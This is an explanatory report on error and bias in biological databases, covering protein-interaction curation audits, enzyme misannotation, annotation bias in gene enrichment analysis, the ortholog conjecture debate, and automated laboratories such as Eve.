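A paper might test thousands of protein pairs with one method, list 300 interactions in a supplementary table, and discuss five of them in the text. If a curator enters one of the other 295, the record matches the paper, but only one unconfirmed result supports the interaction. Such cases are common. In the yeast set that Cusick and colleagues sampled from, more than 60% of the interactions came from papers that reported over ten, and a third came from papers that reported at least 100.

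The treatment of weak evidence may not explain the whole gap. Under the published scoring rule, a 0 meant that the paper did not mention the pair, which Salwinski and colleagues would also have counted as an error. If both teams had applied the rule as written, they should have agreed on the 35 interactions. They probably also disagreed about whether some of the papers reported the interaction.

At least one case was a mistake by any definition. A paper reported that the protein Swc3 binds to a certain partner, but two yeast genes have been called *SWC3*, and the database recorded the wrong one. A program could not have detected the error from the record, since both genes exist and either one's protein could plausibly bind to that partner.

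Both teams had an interest in the answer. Cusick's group mapped interactions with large-scale experiments, and argued in the same article that such experiments can be more reliable than curated literature. Salwinski had worked on the Database of Interacting Proteins, one of the criticized databases. An earlier check somewhat supports the lower figure. In *Comprehensive curation and analysis of global interaction networks in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, Reguly, Breitkreutz and colleagues (2006) reexamined 4,111 of the yeast interactions they had curated and found errors in about 4%, which they corrected. But they were checking their own work, and other researchers had already filtered the network these interactions belonged to, so the error rate may have been higher elsewhere in the collection.

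The 4% figure is the better estimate of how often curators misreported a paper, but it doesn't show that the other 96% of the interactions are real. Only 25 of the 100 interactions were confirmed by several methods, which is the more useful result for judging how many had solid support, though the sample came from the less well-supported part of the database.

### What does a record assert?

Cusick and colleagues also checked interactions in humans and in *Arabidopsis*, a small plant that biologists often study. They counted both interactions and "curation units". For the human data, a curation unit was one interaction as reported in one paper, so an interaction reported in three papers had three units. They counted an interaction as correct if at least one of its units held up. For *Arabidopsis*, they also counted each database's record as a separate unit.

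| Sample | Interactions judged incorrect | Curation units judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Human, several papers each | 16 of 188 (8.5%) | 223 of 585 (38%) |
| Human, one paper each | 72 of 160 (45%) | 72 of 160 (45%) |
| *Arabidopsis* | 6 of 100 (6%) | 24 of 225 (10.7%) |

The first row gives two rates for the same data. A program that uses only whether two human proteins interact would be wrong 8.5% of the time. The problem is bigger for a program that treats the number of supporting papers as a measure of confidence, because 40% of these interactions no longer had more than one supporting paper after the check.

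The most common error in the human data was listing the wrong species. A laboratory might test a mouse protein, and the database would list the interaction under the human one. At least one database did this deliberately for proteins from other species, on the assumption that similar proteins behave alike, but later stopped. Such a record may be accurate if it means that the human proteins probably interact, judging by data from another species, but it is false if it means that someone tested the human proteins. Papers often didn't name the species, and in those cases Cusick and colleagues recorded the proteins as human, so they may have missed some of these errors.

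Curators at two databases can record the same paper differently without either misreading it. *Literature curation of protein interactions* (Turinsky, Razick and colleagues, 2010) compared nine databases' records of 15,471 papers that at least two of them had curated. On average, two databases fully agreed on 42% of the interactions and 62% of the proteins from the same paper. Much of the disagreement came from how curators assigned species, which version of a protein they named and how they represented complexes of several proteins.

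One yeast paper described a complex of six proteins related to actin, a protein that helps give cells their shape. Three databases stored it as five pairs, each joining the protein Arp3 to one of the others. A fourth stored a single record with six members, and a fifth stored both forms. Nobody had misread the paper, but an exact comparison of the two forms would show no agreement.

The choice can change what a program concludes. In the five-pair version, Arp3 has five partners and every other protein has one, so a program looking for the most connected proteins would pick out Arp3. Listing every possible pair instead would give 15 pairs, and all six proteins would have five partners. Reguly and colleagues used the first method, known as the spoke model, throughout their analysis. When a paper reported a complex purified without using one protein to pull out the others, they had to assign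 a "virtual bait" as the center, so that protein's apparent importance came from the curators' choice.

Databases also differ in how much of a large experiment they include. A 2001 paper reported 4,549 interactions from a screen of yeast proteins and classed 841 of them as a more reliable core. BioGRID recorded 848 interactions from the paper, while IntAct, another database, recorded 4,524. Either number is reasonable if users know whether the database aimed to include every reported interaction or only the more reliable ones.

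The databases have not converged since. *Towards a phylogenetically informed approach to solving protein–protein interactions* (2025) compared eight of them and found a median overlap coefficient of 0.35, meaning that in a typical pair, the larger database contained about 35% of the smaller one's interactions. Databases also differ because they curate different papers, so this figure isn't an error rate.

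These disputes show that an error rate has no clear meaning until someone specifies what a record asserts. In a simplified notation, the same database entry could stand for any of these statements:

    reports(paper_1, interacts(protein_a, protein_b))
    interacts(protein_a, protein_b)
    touches_directly(protein_a, protein_b)

The first statement can be true when the other two are false. Keseler and colleagues and Salwinski and colleagues tested the first kind. Cusick and colleagues came closer to testing the second, and for human proteins they required evidence of the third. But a discovery program usually loads the second statement as a fact and reasons from it. The program's users can't tell from the 1.58% error rate how often that fact is false, because the rate leaves out every case in which the paper itself was wrong.

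### Functions assigned by sequence similarity

Most proteins in the large public databases have never been tested in a laboratory, so curators have no paper to read about them. Software instead copies each protein's label from another protein with a closely matching sequence. The accuracy of these labels is separate from how accurately curators read papers.

*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) examined 7,255 sequences that databases had assigned to 37 well-studied enzyme families in six superfamilies. Enzymes in the same superfamily share an ancestor and some of their chemistry, but different families catalyze different reactions, so it is easy to assign a protein to the wrong family within its superfamily.

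Schnoes and colleagues counted a label as wrong if the sequence failed any step of a four-step test. The sequence had to match the patterns of its superfamily, then those of the specific family named in its label. It also had to contain the amino acids that the reaction requires and, finally, score well enough against a statistical model of the family that experts had checked by hand.

Swiss-Prot, a protein database that relies on manual curation, had error rates close to zero for most of the families. GenBank NR and TrEMBL, two large collections with mostly automatic labels, did much worse. So did the protein sequences in KEGG, the database from which Adam's designers took most of their data on genes. The averages for three of the superfamilies show how much the rates varied:

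| Superfamily | GenBank NR | TrEMBL | KEGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terpene cyclases | 5% | 8% | 3% |
| Crotonases | 12% | 32% | 46% |
| Enolases | 24% | 22% | 22% |

In another superfamily, the haloacid dehalogenases, the average exceeded 60%. About 85% of the errors in GenBank NR were overpredictions, in which the label was more specific than the evidence allowed. For example, the evidence might show only that a protein was some kind of enolase, while the label specified a particular reaction.

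The test seems to have been accurate. It correctly classified 26 of the 27 proteins whose functions laboratories later determined. But Schnoes and colleagues chose families that are probably harder than average to tell apart, and they warn against applying their error rates to whole databases. Their data also date from 2005.

*Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* (2021) tested in the laboratory whether 122 proteins from one enzyme class, EC 1.1.3.15, catalyzed the expected reaction. Many did not, and some catalyzed one of four other reactions. From these results and the proteins' sequences, the study inferred that at least 78% of the labels in the class may be wrong. This is strong evidence that mislabeling continued after 2005, although the study covers a single class and the 78% is partly a prediction.

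Wrong labels can spread from one record to another. GenBank NR listed one bacterial protein as a mandelate racemase, but its sequence matched a different enzyme, fuconate dehydratase. Eleven other proteins had very similar sequences and the same wrong label. Most likely, someone mislabeled one protein, and software or people then copied the label to related proteins as those proteins entered the database. With each copy, later searches returned one more match with the same wrong name.

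The records don't include enough provenance to confirm that wrong labels were copied from one protein to similar ones. The same flawed method might have mislabeled each protein separately. However, Schnoes and colleagues traced the errors over time and found that early mislabeled proteins were followed in later years by similar proteins with the same wrong labels. Almost none of the labels they tested were wrong among sequences deposited in 1993, compared with about 40% among those deposited in 2005.

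Schnoes and colleagues rechecked a random sample of 111 mislabeled sequences and found that only three had been corrected. GenBank NR is partly an archive, and the people who submit a sequence own its label, so other researchers usually can't change it. Even if the owner corrects a label, other labels copied from it are hard to find, because the records seldom state where a label came from.

Software can also misread a label that is deliberately incomplete. An EC number has four parts, and curators leave the last part blank when they know the general type of reaction but not the exact one. *ENZYMAP* cites a study of databases that treated a partial number as a match for every reaction with the same partial number. In KEGG, this gave incorrect reaction links to 58 of the 135 *E. coli* genes with partial numbers. The curators had correctly recorded that the exact reaction was unknown, but the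 conversion to a network linked the genes to specific reactions anyway.

Errors like these could have affected Adam, which relied on the EC numbers of genes in other organisms. For example, a wrong label on the rat gene behind its three hypotheses about EC 2.6.1.39 could have led it to the wrong yeast genes. Unlike a program that only reads databases, Adam also ran growth experiments, which gave it a chance to catch such a mistake.

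Evidence codes let a program separate labels based on experiments from those based on sequence similarity. Schnoes and colleagues recommend them for this reason, and also advise labeling a protein only as specifically as the evidence allows. Under the second recommendation, many proteins would lose the precise labels that a system like Adam uses to form hypotheses. Evidence codes can also be wrong, as the ArtQ annotation shows.

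### How small error rates add up

A discovery system often needs many facts to reach one conclusion. If each fact has a probability *p* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* facts is wrong is:

    1 − (1 − p)^n

With the 1.58% rate from Keseler and colleagues, a conclusion that depends on 10 facts has about a 15% chance of including a bad one. With 50 facts the chance is about 55%. The result changes a lot with the rate:

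| Error rate per fact | 10 facts | 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28% (low end of the EcoCyc interval) | 3% | 13% |
| 1.58% (EcoCyc and CGD together) | 15% | 55% |
| 3.8% (recheck by Salwinski and colleagues) | 32% | 86% |
| 22% (enolase labels in KEGG) | 92% | over 99% |

An error in a database doesn't always lead to a wrong conclusion. If a model of yeast contains two routes to lysine and one includes a false reaction, the model still correctly predicts that yeast can make lysine. But it would wrongly predict that yeast survives losing the real route. The formula gives the risk that a conclusion is wrong only if the conclusion depends on every fact.

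The formula also assumes that errors are independent. This fails when facts come from the same paper, the same curator or the same automatic search. Suppose the 50 facts fall into ten groups of five, and the facts in each group are either all right or all wrong. The chance of at least one error falls from 55% to 15%, because there are now only ten independent chances for an error. The expected number of wrong facts remains 0.79, but errors now come five at a time, and five wrong facts that support each other may mislead a system that could tolerate one.

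Dependence between records does more harm when a program counts each record as separate evidence. Labels for enolases in GenBank NR are wrong 24% of the time on average. If that rate applied independently to each of the twelve proteins labeled as mandelate racemase, the chance that all twelve labels were wrong would be about 1 in 27 million. If eleven of the labels were copied from the first, the chance would be 24%. A program can't determine which calculation applies unless the records include the source of each label.

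The average error rate is also a poor guide to the accuracy of records that a system selects because they are unusual. Suppose a database has 1,000 facts, 16 of them wrong, and a program looks for facts that conflict with its model because they might point to a discovery. If half of the wrong facts and 1% of the correct ones conflict with the model, the program will flag about 8 wrong facts and 10 correct ones. About 44% of its leads would be errors, compared with 1.6% of the whole database. Checking these facts against the original papers is therefore more useful than checking a random sample.

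### Measuring automatic curation

Automatic curation could cover far more papers than human curators can read, but its accuracy varies by task. When Keseler and colleagues reviewed the programs available in 2014, the best were fairly good at recognizing gene and protein names, scoring 80–94%. They were poor at choosing GO terms from a paper's text, a task on which two systems in a 2013 competition scored 33.9% and 26%.

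These are F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of a program's records that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct records that it found:

    F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program's F1 score of 33.9% isn't comparable to the 98.4% accuracy that Keseler and colleagues found for human curators, because their study measured only precision. A curator with 98.4% precision who entered only a fifth of the facts in each paper would have an F1 score of about 33%. The 2014 programs may well have been much worse than people, but these two numbers don't show by how much.

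The 2013 programs came long before today's language models, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a model from 2025 or 2026 can curate a paper. None of the audits described above tested a language model, and a model's accuracy can't be inferred from their results. A model might avoid the human mistake of overlooking a figure but still confuse two genes that share a name. To compare a model with the curators of EcoCyc and CGD, researchers would need people to check a random sample of its records against the cited papers, using the same definition of an error.

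To save time, researchers often score a program against an existing database, but this can make a good program look bad. Reguly and colleagues compared their yeast records with three other databases and found that those databases had missed 36–50% of the interactions in the papers that both had covered. If a set of papers contains 100 interactions and the database has only 64 of them, a program that finds all 100 without a mistake will have a recall of 100% but an apparent precision of 64%, because the scoring counts the other 36 as false. Its F1 score will be 78%. If the database has only 50 of the interactions, the same program's F1 score will be 67%.

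A model that saw the database during training might reproduce the curators' records, including their errors, without getting the information from the paper. A record that names the wrong *SWC3* gene in an interaction would be scored as correct if the database contained the same mistake. Papers published after the model's training ended, with records that curators have not yet released, would give a fairer test.

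## How do gaps and uneven coverage in databases change conclusions?

A program can draw wrong conclusions from a database even when every record is correct. Biologists study some genes far more than others, curators can't read every paper, and many experiments detect only one kind of result. A program that doesn't account for this may report a difference between genes that only reflects how much each was studied.

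### Enrichment analysis with 20 genes

An experiment that compares patients with healthy people can measure thousands of genes at once, and often produces a list of several hundred that are more or less active in the patients. To interpret the list, researchers usually run an enrichment analysis, which tests whether it contains more genes from a category, often a Gene Ontology (GO) term, than chance predicts.

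Suppose an organism has 20 genes and an experiment puts five of them on the list. The database annotates four of the 20 genes with "immune response", and two of those four are on the list. Chance predicts one (5 × 4/20). If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the probability of finding two or more by chance is:

    [C(4,2) × C(16,3) + C(4,3) × C(16,2) + C(4,4) × C(16,1)] / C(20,5)
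    = (3,360 + 480 + 16) / 15,504 ≈ 0.25

This is well above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the researchers would not report an immune response. Curators then read some more papers and correctly add the term to two more genes. The effect depends on which two:

| Annotations | Genes with the term | Of these, on the list | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Two added, both on the list | 6 | 4 | 0.014 |
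| Two added, neither on the list | 6 | 2 | 0.48 |

The experiment and its list of five genes are the same in all three rows.

The result also depends on how the program treats missing annotations. Suppose that ten of the 20 genes have no annotations of any kind, and that none of these ten is on the list. The calculation above counts them as genes without an immune function, which is the closed-world assumption. If the program leaves them out because nothing is known about them, the probability in the second row rises from 0.014 to 0.26, and the result is no longer statistically significant.

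### Old experiments and new versions of the Gene Ontology

Tomczak and colleagues measured how much this matters using 104 disease signatures, which are lists of genes whose activity differs in a disease, derived from more than 23,000 human samples. They ran an enrichment analysis on each signature with every pairing of yearly ontology and annotation files from 2004 to 2015, and compared the significant terms with those from the March 2015 files. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of terms that two results share divided by the number that appear in either. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical results.

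New annotations changed the results more than new ontology terms did. The 2004 ontology gave a median index of 0.27 when the annotations were fixed at January 2015. When the ontology was fixed at that date instead, annotations from 2010 or earlier gave medians between 0.038 and 0.1.

The influenza signature shows how this happened. Biologists have known since 1981 that the body responds to influenza by producing interferon-gamma, an immune signalling protein. But GO had no term "response to interferon-gamma" until March 2008, and until 2011 only 15 human genes were annotated with it. Two of the 15 were among the 967 genes in the influenza signature. In a genome of 20,000 genes, about 0.7 would be expected there by chance, so two was unremarkable. By 2012 the term covered 87 genes, and the same signature gave a significant result for it. Tomczak and colleagues think the 2009 influenza pandemic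 prompted the research behind many of the new annotations. Influenza papers increased from 2,824 in 2008 to 5,586 in 2010, but the timing is their only evidence for the link.

Newer files did not always give the expected answer. Cancer cells divide too much, so "cell cycle" should be significant in cancer signatures. The term has existed since 2001 and covered 386 human genes in 2004, but it was not significant for the lung or pancreatic cancer signature until 2008. After that, it stayed significant for pancreatic cancer but not for lung cancer.

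The low Jaccard scores may overstate how much the results contradict each other. The influenza signature had four significant terms in 2004 and 112 in 2015. Even if all four were among the 112, the index would be only 4/112, or 0.036. A low score can therefore mean that the later analysis added to the earlier one. Tomczak and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether results stayed the same, not whether different results were compatible.

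This helps explain why a 2012 study by Groß and colleagues found enrichment results fairly stable. That study used a version from 2007, the middle of its period, as the reference, so it never compared files more than about four years apart. It also gave credit for closely related terms. Both teams found small changes from one year to the next, but Tomczak and colleagues tracked them long enough to see them add up.

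### Do researchers follow the annotations?

Gaps matter more when they don't close at random. Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018) argue in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research* that this is true of gene annotations, because researchers choose genes that already have many. A gene with no annotations drops out of an enrichment analysis, so nobody follows it up and it stays unannotated.

The team combined gene-activity data from 619 studies and over 41,000 patients, covering 104 conditions. For each condition, this gave a ranking of genes by how strongly their activity differed in patients. They compared the ranking with the number of papers linking each gene to the disease, using only pairs with at least ten papers. The table shows Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and run from −1 to 1:

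| Comparison | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on a gene and disease, and strength of the activity data | −0.003 | 0.836 |
| Papers on a gene and disease, and strength of the genetic data | 0.017 | 0.836 |
| Papers on a gene and disease, and the gene's GO annotations | 0.110 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The genetic data came from studies that search the genome for variants more common in patients. A gene's number of annotations predicted how many papers it had, but neither kind of molecular evidence did.

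But a correlation of 0.110 is weak. Annotation counts account for only about 1% of the variation in the ranking by papers, and the p-value is tiny because the sample was large. The direction of cause is also unclear. Curators make annotations from papers, so a much-studied gene will have more annotations whatever drew researchers to it. The ten-paper minimum also removed nearly all the neglected genes, so the study can't show whether the genes researchers picked were at least better candidates than the ones they ignored.

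Haynes and colleagues found separate evidence that new annotations tend to go to genes that already have them. They measured how unevenly annotations are spread with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every gene has the same number and close to 1 if a single gene has nearly all of them. For human genes in GO, the coefficient rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017. In simulations, the rise best matched models in which new annotations increasingly favored the genes that had started with the most.

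This coefficient covers only genes with at least one annotation. The study counted 9,664 such genes in 2001 and 17,314 in 2017, out of about 20,700 protein-coding genes. If the remaining genes are included with zero annotations each, the coefficient falls from roughly 0.65 in 2001 to 0.56 in 2017 instead of rising. Both results are accurate, because annotations became less evenly spread among annotated genes while many genes that had none in 2001 gained their first.

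### Large experiments that answer narrow questions

Some of the unevenness comes from laboratory methods. In *Biases in the Experimental Annotations of Protein Function*, Schnoes, Ream and colleagues (2013) examined the 76,137 papers behind the experimental GO annotations in a major protein database. Of these papers, 108 (0.14%) annotated 100 or more proteins each and together supplied 25% of the annotated proteins, while 96% annotated fewer than ten each.

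An experiment on hundreds of proteins usually measures the same property of each one. Mass spectrometry, for example, can identify the proteins in one part of a cell but does not show what they do. In the 108 large papers, 57% of the terms described a protein's location and only 5% described its molecular function, compared with 22–26% in the smaller papers. Some methods also miss effects in certain tissues. RNA interference can't silence genes in the central nervous system if the silencing RNA doesn't cross from the blood into the brain, so a screen that uses it may find no nerve defects even if silencing those genes in the brain would cause them.

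The effect differs between species. Large experiments were the only source of experimental annotations for 62% of the annotated proteins in fission yeast, 47% in the worm *C. elegans* and 35% in humans, but for only 9% in baker's yeast. A program comparing the two yeasts might conclude that fission yeast proteins have fewer molecular functions, when biologists have just run fewer small experiments on them.

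Coverage has improved since then but is still very uneven. Ryan, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era*, surveyed human GO annotations from October 2024. The gene for transforming growth factor beta 1, a protein that regulates cell growth, appeared under more than 1,000 terms. Another gene, known only by its position on chromosome 6, appeared under two, and 611 protein-coding genes appeared under none. The survey included automatic annotations, so a gene with a few terms may never have been studied in an experiment.

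Databases also differ in which genes they assign to the same category. Ryan and colleagues report that three databases list 148, 312 and 135 genes for "Wnt signaling", a system that cells use to communicate during development. Only 73 genes are on all three lists. An enrichment analysis of the same experiment could therefore find Wnt signaling with one database and miss it with another.

### The dispute over orthologs

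The low similarity score for the human and mouse versions of *MAP4K2* was one case in a longer dispute about a basic assumption of biology. Orthologs are genes in different species that descend from one gene in the species' last common ancestor. Paralogs are genes that arose by duplication within a genome. The assumption, called the "ortholog conjecture", is that orthologs keep more similar functions than paralogs do, because after a duplication one copy can change while the other keeps the original function. Software often relies on this assumption when it assigns a mouse gene's function to a human gene.

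In *Testing the Ortholog Conjecture with Comparative Functional Genomic Data from Mammals* (2011), Nehrt, Clark and colleagues tested the conjecture on 2,579 pairs of human and mouse orthologs and 21,771 pairs of paralogs. They scored each pair by how many experimentally supported GO terms the two genes shared. For biological processes, orthologs scored between 0.4 and 0.5 on average, whether their protein sequences were 51% or 99% identical. Paralogs with very similar sequences scored higher, and paralogs within one species scored higher than those in different species. They proposed that a gene's function depends mainly on its cellular context, which genes in the same species share.

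Nehrt and colleagues knew that the records might be uneven and ran several checks. They repeated the analysis using only functions that biologists had studied in both species, then only pairs whose annotations came from different papers, and then only pairs with the same evidence codes. Paralogs still scored higher. They also scored higher in a separate comparison of gene activity in 25 tissues, which used no annotations.

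In their reply, Thomas and colleagues argued that the score measured agreement between records, not between functions. The GO hierarchy made the problem worse. Their table listed more than 60 process terms for human *MAP4K2*, all of which followed from a single direct annotation about activating another enzyme. The mouse gene's 11 terms followed from one annotation about moving vesicles. As a result, one experiment in each species led to what looked like dozens of differences between the genes.

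A vague record could have the same effect as a missing one. The mouse gene *Thra* codes for a thyroid hormone receptor, but its annotation used only a general term for a type of receptor. The mouse estrogen receptor had the same general term, while the human version of *Thra* had the specific one. The mouse thyroid receptor therefore scored as more similar to the estrogen receptor than to the human thyroid receptor.

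Thomas and colleagues also showed that the imbalance affected the whole database. Mouse genes had 22,114 annotations about development and human genes had 3,197, because researchers can breed mutant mice and watch them develop. For protein binding, mouse genes had 6,151 annotations and human genes had 12,318, since much of the human work uses isolated cells and proteins. As a result, any two mouse genes will tend to look more alike than a mouse gene and a human gene, whether or not they are related. The check that used only functions studied in both species couldn't remove this bias, because a function studied in both species can still be studied much more often in one.

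### Correcting the bias

Altenhoff, Studer and colleagues (2012), in *Resolving the Ortholog Conjecture*, tried to correct for such biases across 395,328 pairs of genes from 13 species. They found that both annotations in a pair came from a single paper about 40 times as often for paralogs within a species as for orthologs. Genes annotated from the same paper, or from papers that shared an author, had more similar annotations. The team removed these pairs, then subtracted the similarity of randomly chosen genes from the same species. After these corrections, orthologs were slightly more similar than paralogs.

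Chen and Zhang (2012), in *The Ortholog Conjecture Is Untestable by the Current Gene Ontology*, doubted that any correction would be enough. They looked at 31 pairs of human and mouse orthologs with identical protein sequences, where both genes had been studied in the same paper. Identical proteins should do nearly the same things, but eight of the pairs had no annotations in common. In some cases, the researchers had run different experiments on the two genes. In others, a curator had made a mistake or had recorded a result from monkeys or rats as an experiment on the human or mouse gene. That last practice assumes that orthologs share functions, which makes the test circular.

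Chen and Zhang also followed a fixed set of genes through the GO releases from 2006 to 2011. For biological processes, the similarity of orthologs grew by 14.8% a year, compared with 5.6% for paralogs duplicated before humans and mice split and 1.4% for those duplicated after it. If these trends continued, orthologs would overtake the older paralogs by 2018 in all three branches of GO.

*The ortholog conjecture revisited* (Stamboulian, Guerrero and colleagues, 2020) used annotations from March 2018, drawn from more than 80,000 papers, and still found that paralogs within a species were more similar in function than orthologs. Two members of the 2011 team worked on the study. When the researchers removed pairs with shared authors and corrected for background similarity, as Altenhoff and colleagues had done, recent paralogs were only slightly more similar than orthologs.

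The failed forecast counts against the idea that more data would soon reverse the result. But it isn't a clean test of Chen and Zhang's explanation, because they tracked genes that already had annotations in 2006. The 2018 data included many newly annotated genes, whose records would still have had large gaps.

Stamboulian and colleagues distinguished how functions evolve from how best to predict them. If biologists study tails only in mice, other mouse genes will be the best guide to which mouse genes affect tails. That isn't evidence about whether function changes faster after duplication, but it still helps a program predict annotations. In their tests on human and mouse genes, leaving out orthologs reduced prediction accuracy by 10.2% on average, and leaving out paralogs reduced it by 10.0%. They concluded that programs should use both.

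### Evidence that doesn't depend on annotations

Gene activity data don't have GO's gaps because one experiment measures all the genes in the same way. The 2011 team had used microarrays, which detect each gene with its own probe, so differences between probes can look like differences between species. Chen and Zhang used RNA sequencing, which doesn't have this problem, and found that in most comparisons, activity was more similar between orthologs than between paralogs. *Tissue-Specificity of Gene Expression Diverges Slowly between Orthologs, and Rapidly between Paralogs* reached a similar conclusion by looking at how tissue-specific each gene's activity is.

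In 2018 Dunn and colleagues reanalyzed the tissue data with a method that accounts for the genes' family trees, and the support for the conjecture disappeared. Begum and Robinson-Rechavi (2020), in *Special Care Is Needed in Applying Phylogenetic Comparative Methods to Gene Trees*, then found a problem with the dates in those trees. One gene duplication had an estimated age of about 11.8 trillion years, about 2,600 times the age of the Earth. Such long branches made change after duplication look slow, and the analysis gave the same answer even when Begum and Robinson-Rechavi randomly shuffled the tissue data. With corrected trees, the data gave some support to the conjecture, though in one of the analyses only for the younger duplications. Robinson-Rechavi had also worked on the 2012 study that defended the conjecture, so the two sides have largely been checking each other's work.

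Gene activity is only a rough guide to function, and swapping genes between species tests it more directly. *Evaluating Pretrained Protein Language Model Embeddings as Proxies for Functional Similarity* (Shaw, Love and McWhite, 2025) collected 22 cases in which biologists had deleted a yeast gene and tried to replace it with either of two related copies from humans or a plant, and only one copy worked. In 19 of these cases, the working copy was the one whose sequence was more similar to the yeast gene's. This fits the finding in *Unveiling the functional fate of duplicated genes through expression profiling* (2025) that the least-changed copy tends to keep the original function. Both results suggest that it matters which copy a program takes a function from, though neither shows that orthologs in general are more alike than paralogs.

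Specialists now mostly accept a weak form of the conjecture. Perez, Hurm and Liberles (2025), in *Understanding Functional Evolution in Orthologs and Paralogs*, call it generally supported and attribute the 2011 result to bias. Glover and Liberles (2025), in *Perspectives on Orthology During the Quest for Orthologs*, write that orthologs often, but not always, keep their function. *A Multi-level Perspective on the Evolution of Orthologs and Their Functions* recommends testing whether two orthologs have the same function before copying annotations between them. Annotations still can't establish how much faster paralogs change, and the 2020 study is still a reason to be cautious about the size of any difference.

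Filling the gaps by inference could make the ortholog conjecture harder to test. According to *Quest for Orthologs in the era of Data Deluge and AI*, curators have modeled how functions were gained and lost in all of the roughly 6,500 gene families that include human protein-coding genes. These models can supply annotations for genes that nobody has studied. But a program that used the inferred annotations to test the conjecture would partly be testing the curators' assumptions about evolution.

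### Well-connected items in knowledge graphs

Uneven coverage takes a different form in a knowledge graph, where a much-studied gene has many links. Programs often predict a missing link, such as one between a gene and a disease, from the neighbors that the two share. A gene with many links will share some neighbors with almost any other item.

Suppose a graph contains 1,000 biological processes, 20 of them linked to a disease. Gene A has links to 100 processes and gene B to five. A shares three processes with the disease and B shares two, so a program that counts shared processes ranks A first. But if A's links had nothing to do with the disease, it would still share two processes on average, and three or more about 32% of the time. Under the same assumption, B would share two or more about 0.4% of the time. B is the more surprising match, but it ranks second because fewer people have studied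 it.

The databases that supply such links are very uneven. Haynes and colleagues measured a Gini coefficient of 0.70 for the number of drugs linked to each human gene in DrugBank, a database of drugs and their targets, and 0.82 for the number of papers linking genes to diseases. Both are well above the 0.47 for GO. If a graph used those papers as its links between genes and diseases, the best-connected genes would not be the ones with the strongest molecular evidence, given the correlation of −0.003. Haynes and colleagues did not run a prediction program, so their figures do not show how much of the unevenness in the data would reach the predictions.

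A program can correct for this by comparing the number of shared links with the number expected by chance, as in the example. But testing the program on links that researchers report later may not reveal the problem. If new records go mostly to genes that already have many, a program that always picks well-connected genes will score well even if it uses no information about the disease.

### Does uneven coverage reflect real importance?

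A gene may have many records because it really is important. *TP53*, which helps to prevent cancer, had more than 7,700 papers when Tomczak and colleagues counted, and its importance is not disputed. A program that fully corrected for the number of links would discard this evidence of importance.

Haynes and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say researchers may have had good reasons to study some genes that don't show up in gene-activity data, and give *BRCA1* in breast cancer and *CD4* in HIV infection as examples. Inherited mutations in *BRCA1* raise the risk of breast cancer whether or not the gene's activity differs in a tumor, and HIV uses the CD4 protein to enter cells. So a gene can rank low in the activity data and still be important, and the correlation of −0.003 doesn't mean that researchers have been choosing genes without good reason.

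They are more concerned about genes with strong molecular evidence and hardly any papers. One of their examples is *PTK7*, which their group linked to lung cancer when little was known about its function. Other researchers then developed a drug that targets it. The drug shrank tumors in preclinical tests and completed a first trial in patients. Tomczak and colleagues describe a test for sepsis based on the activity of 11 genes. It detected sepsis two to five days before doctors diagnosed it. Seven of the genes had fewer than ten papers each.

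These cases show that important genes can go unstudied, but they are successes that the researchers picked from their own work. Neither paper reports how many little-studied genes looked promising but failed in follow-up. A fairer comparison would take well-known and obscure genes with equally strong molecular evidence, run the same follow-up experiments on both groups, and count how often the results confirmed each group's leads. If the well-known genes did better, their extra records would carry information about importance. If the two groups did equally well, a program that favored well-known genes would waste experiments.

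## What have later automated laboratories shown?

Physical experiments give a discovery system evidence that nobody curated, so they might correct a bad record or a poor representation. Adam's experiments did this only partly, because growth tests could refute a wrong hypothesis but not supply the missing explanation for *BCY1*. Among later laboratories, Eve looked for drugs and then tested claims from cancer papers, Genesis grows yeast under closely controlled conditions, and the A-Lab in California makes inorganic powders.

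### Eve's search for drugs

Ross King's group designed Eve for the early stages of drug development. Reder, Gower and colleagues (2023) report in *Genesis-DB* that Eve combined logical induction, active learning and econometric modeling. Its work identified triclosan, a common antibacterial ingredient, as a possible malaria drug.

A program of this type usually represents a compound as a list of chemical features and a test result as a number. Induction means learning rules that connect the two. Active learning means using earlier results to choose which compounds to test next. An econometric model compares the cost of a test with the value of a hit. People choose the features, the cut-off for a hit and the prices.

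Suppose a test costs $2 and a hit is worth $400. Testing a compound then pays if its chance of being a hit is above 0.5%. The program estimates one compound's chance at 0.3% and skips it. That estimate may be far too low because the list of features leaves out the part of the molecule that matters, but the robot never tests the compound, so no result will reveal the error. If someone raises the value of a hit to $800, the threshold falls to 0.25% and the robot tests the compound. Testing a few compounds at random would also help reveal such errors.

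### Testing claims from breast cancer papers

King's group later used Eve to check published findings. Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, looked at claims that a drug raises or lowers the expression of a gene, meaning how much RNA or protein cells make from it. Few of the claims got as far as an experiment:

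| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Papers on breast cancer | 12,260 |
| Statements extracted by text-mining software | about 35,925 |
| Statements chosen for testing | 74 |
| Significant change in gene expression in at least one test | 43 |
| Change matched the paper's claim | 22 |

The team chose the 74 statements by keeping those about genes in two existing models of breast cancer and about compounds that were easy to buy, then narrowing the list to cancer drugs and dietary supplements. Because this was not a random sample, the results don't show how many of the other 35,851 statements would hold up. The final 22 include one drug–gene pair twice, because it passed in two types of cells, so they cover 21 different pairs.

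Two teams ran the tests months apart in the same laboratory, each using two standard lines of breast cancer cells. They compared the number of repeat measurements in which expression rose with the number in which it fell. If all six repeats go the same way, for example, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031. Roper and colleagues called a statement "repeatable" if either team found a significant change in either cell line, which gave each statement up to four chances. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests were independent, about 14 of the 74 statements would pass by luck. In fact 43 passed, well above that number, but some of them are probably false alarms.

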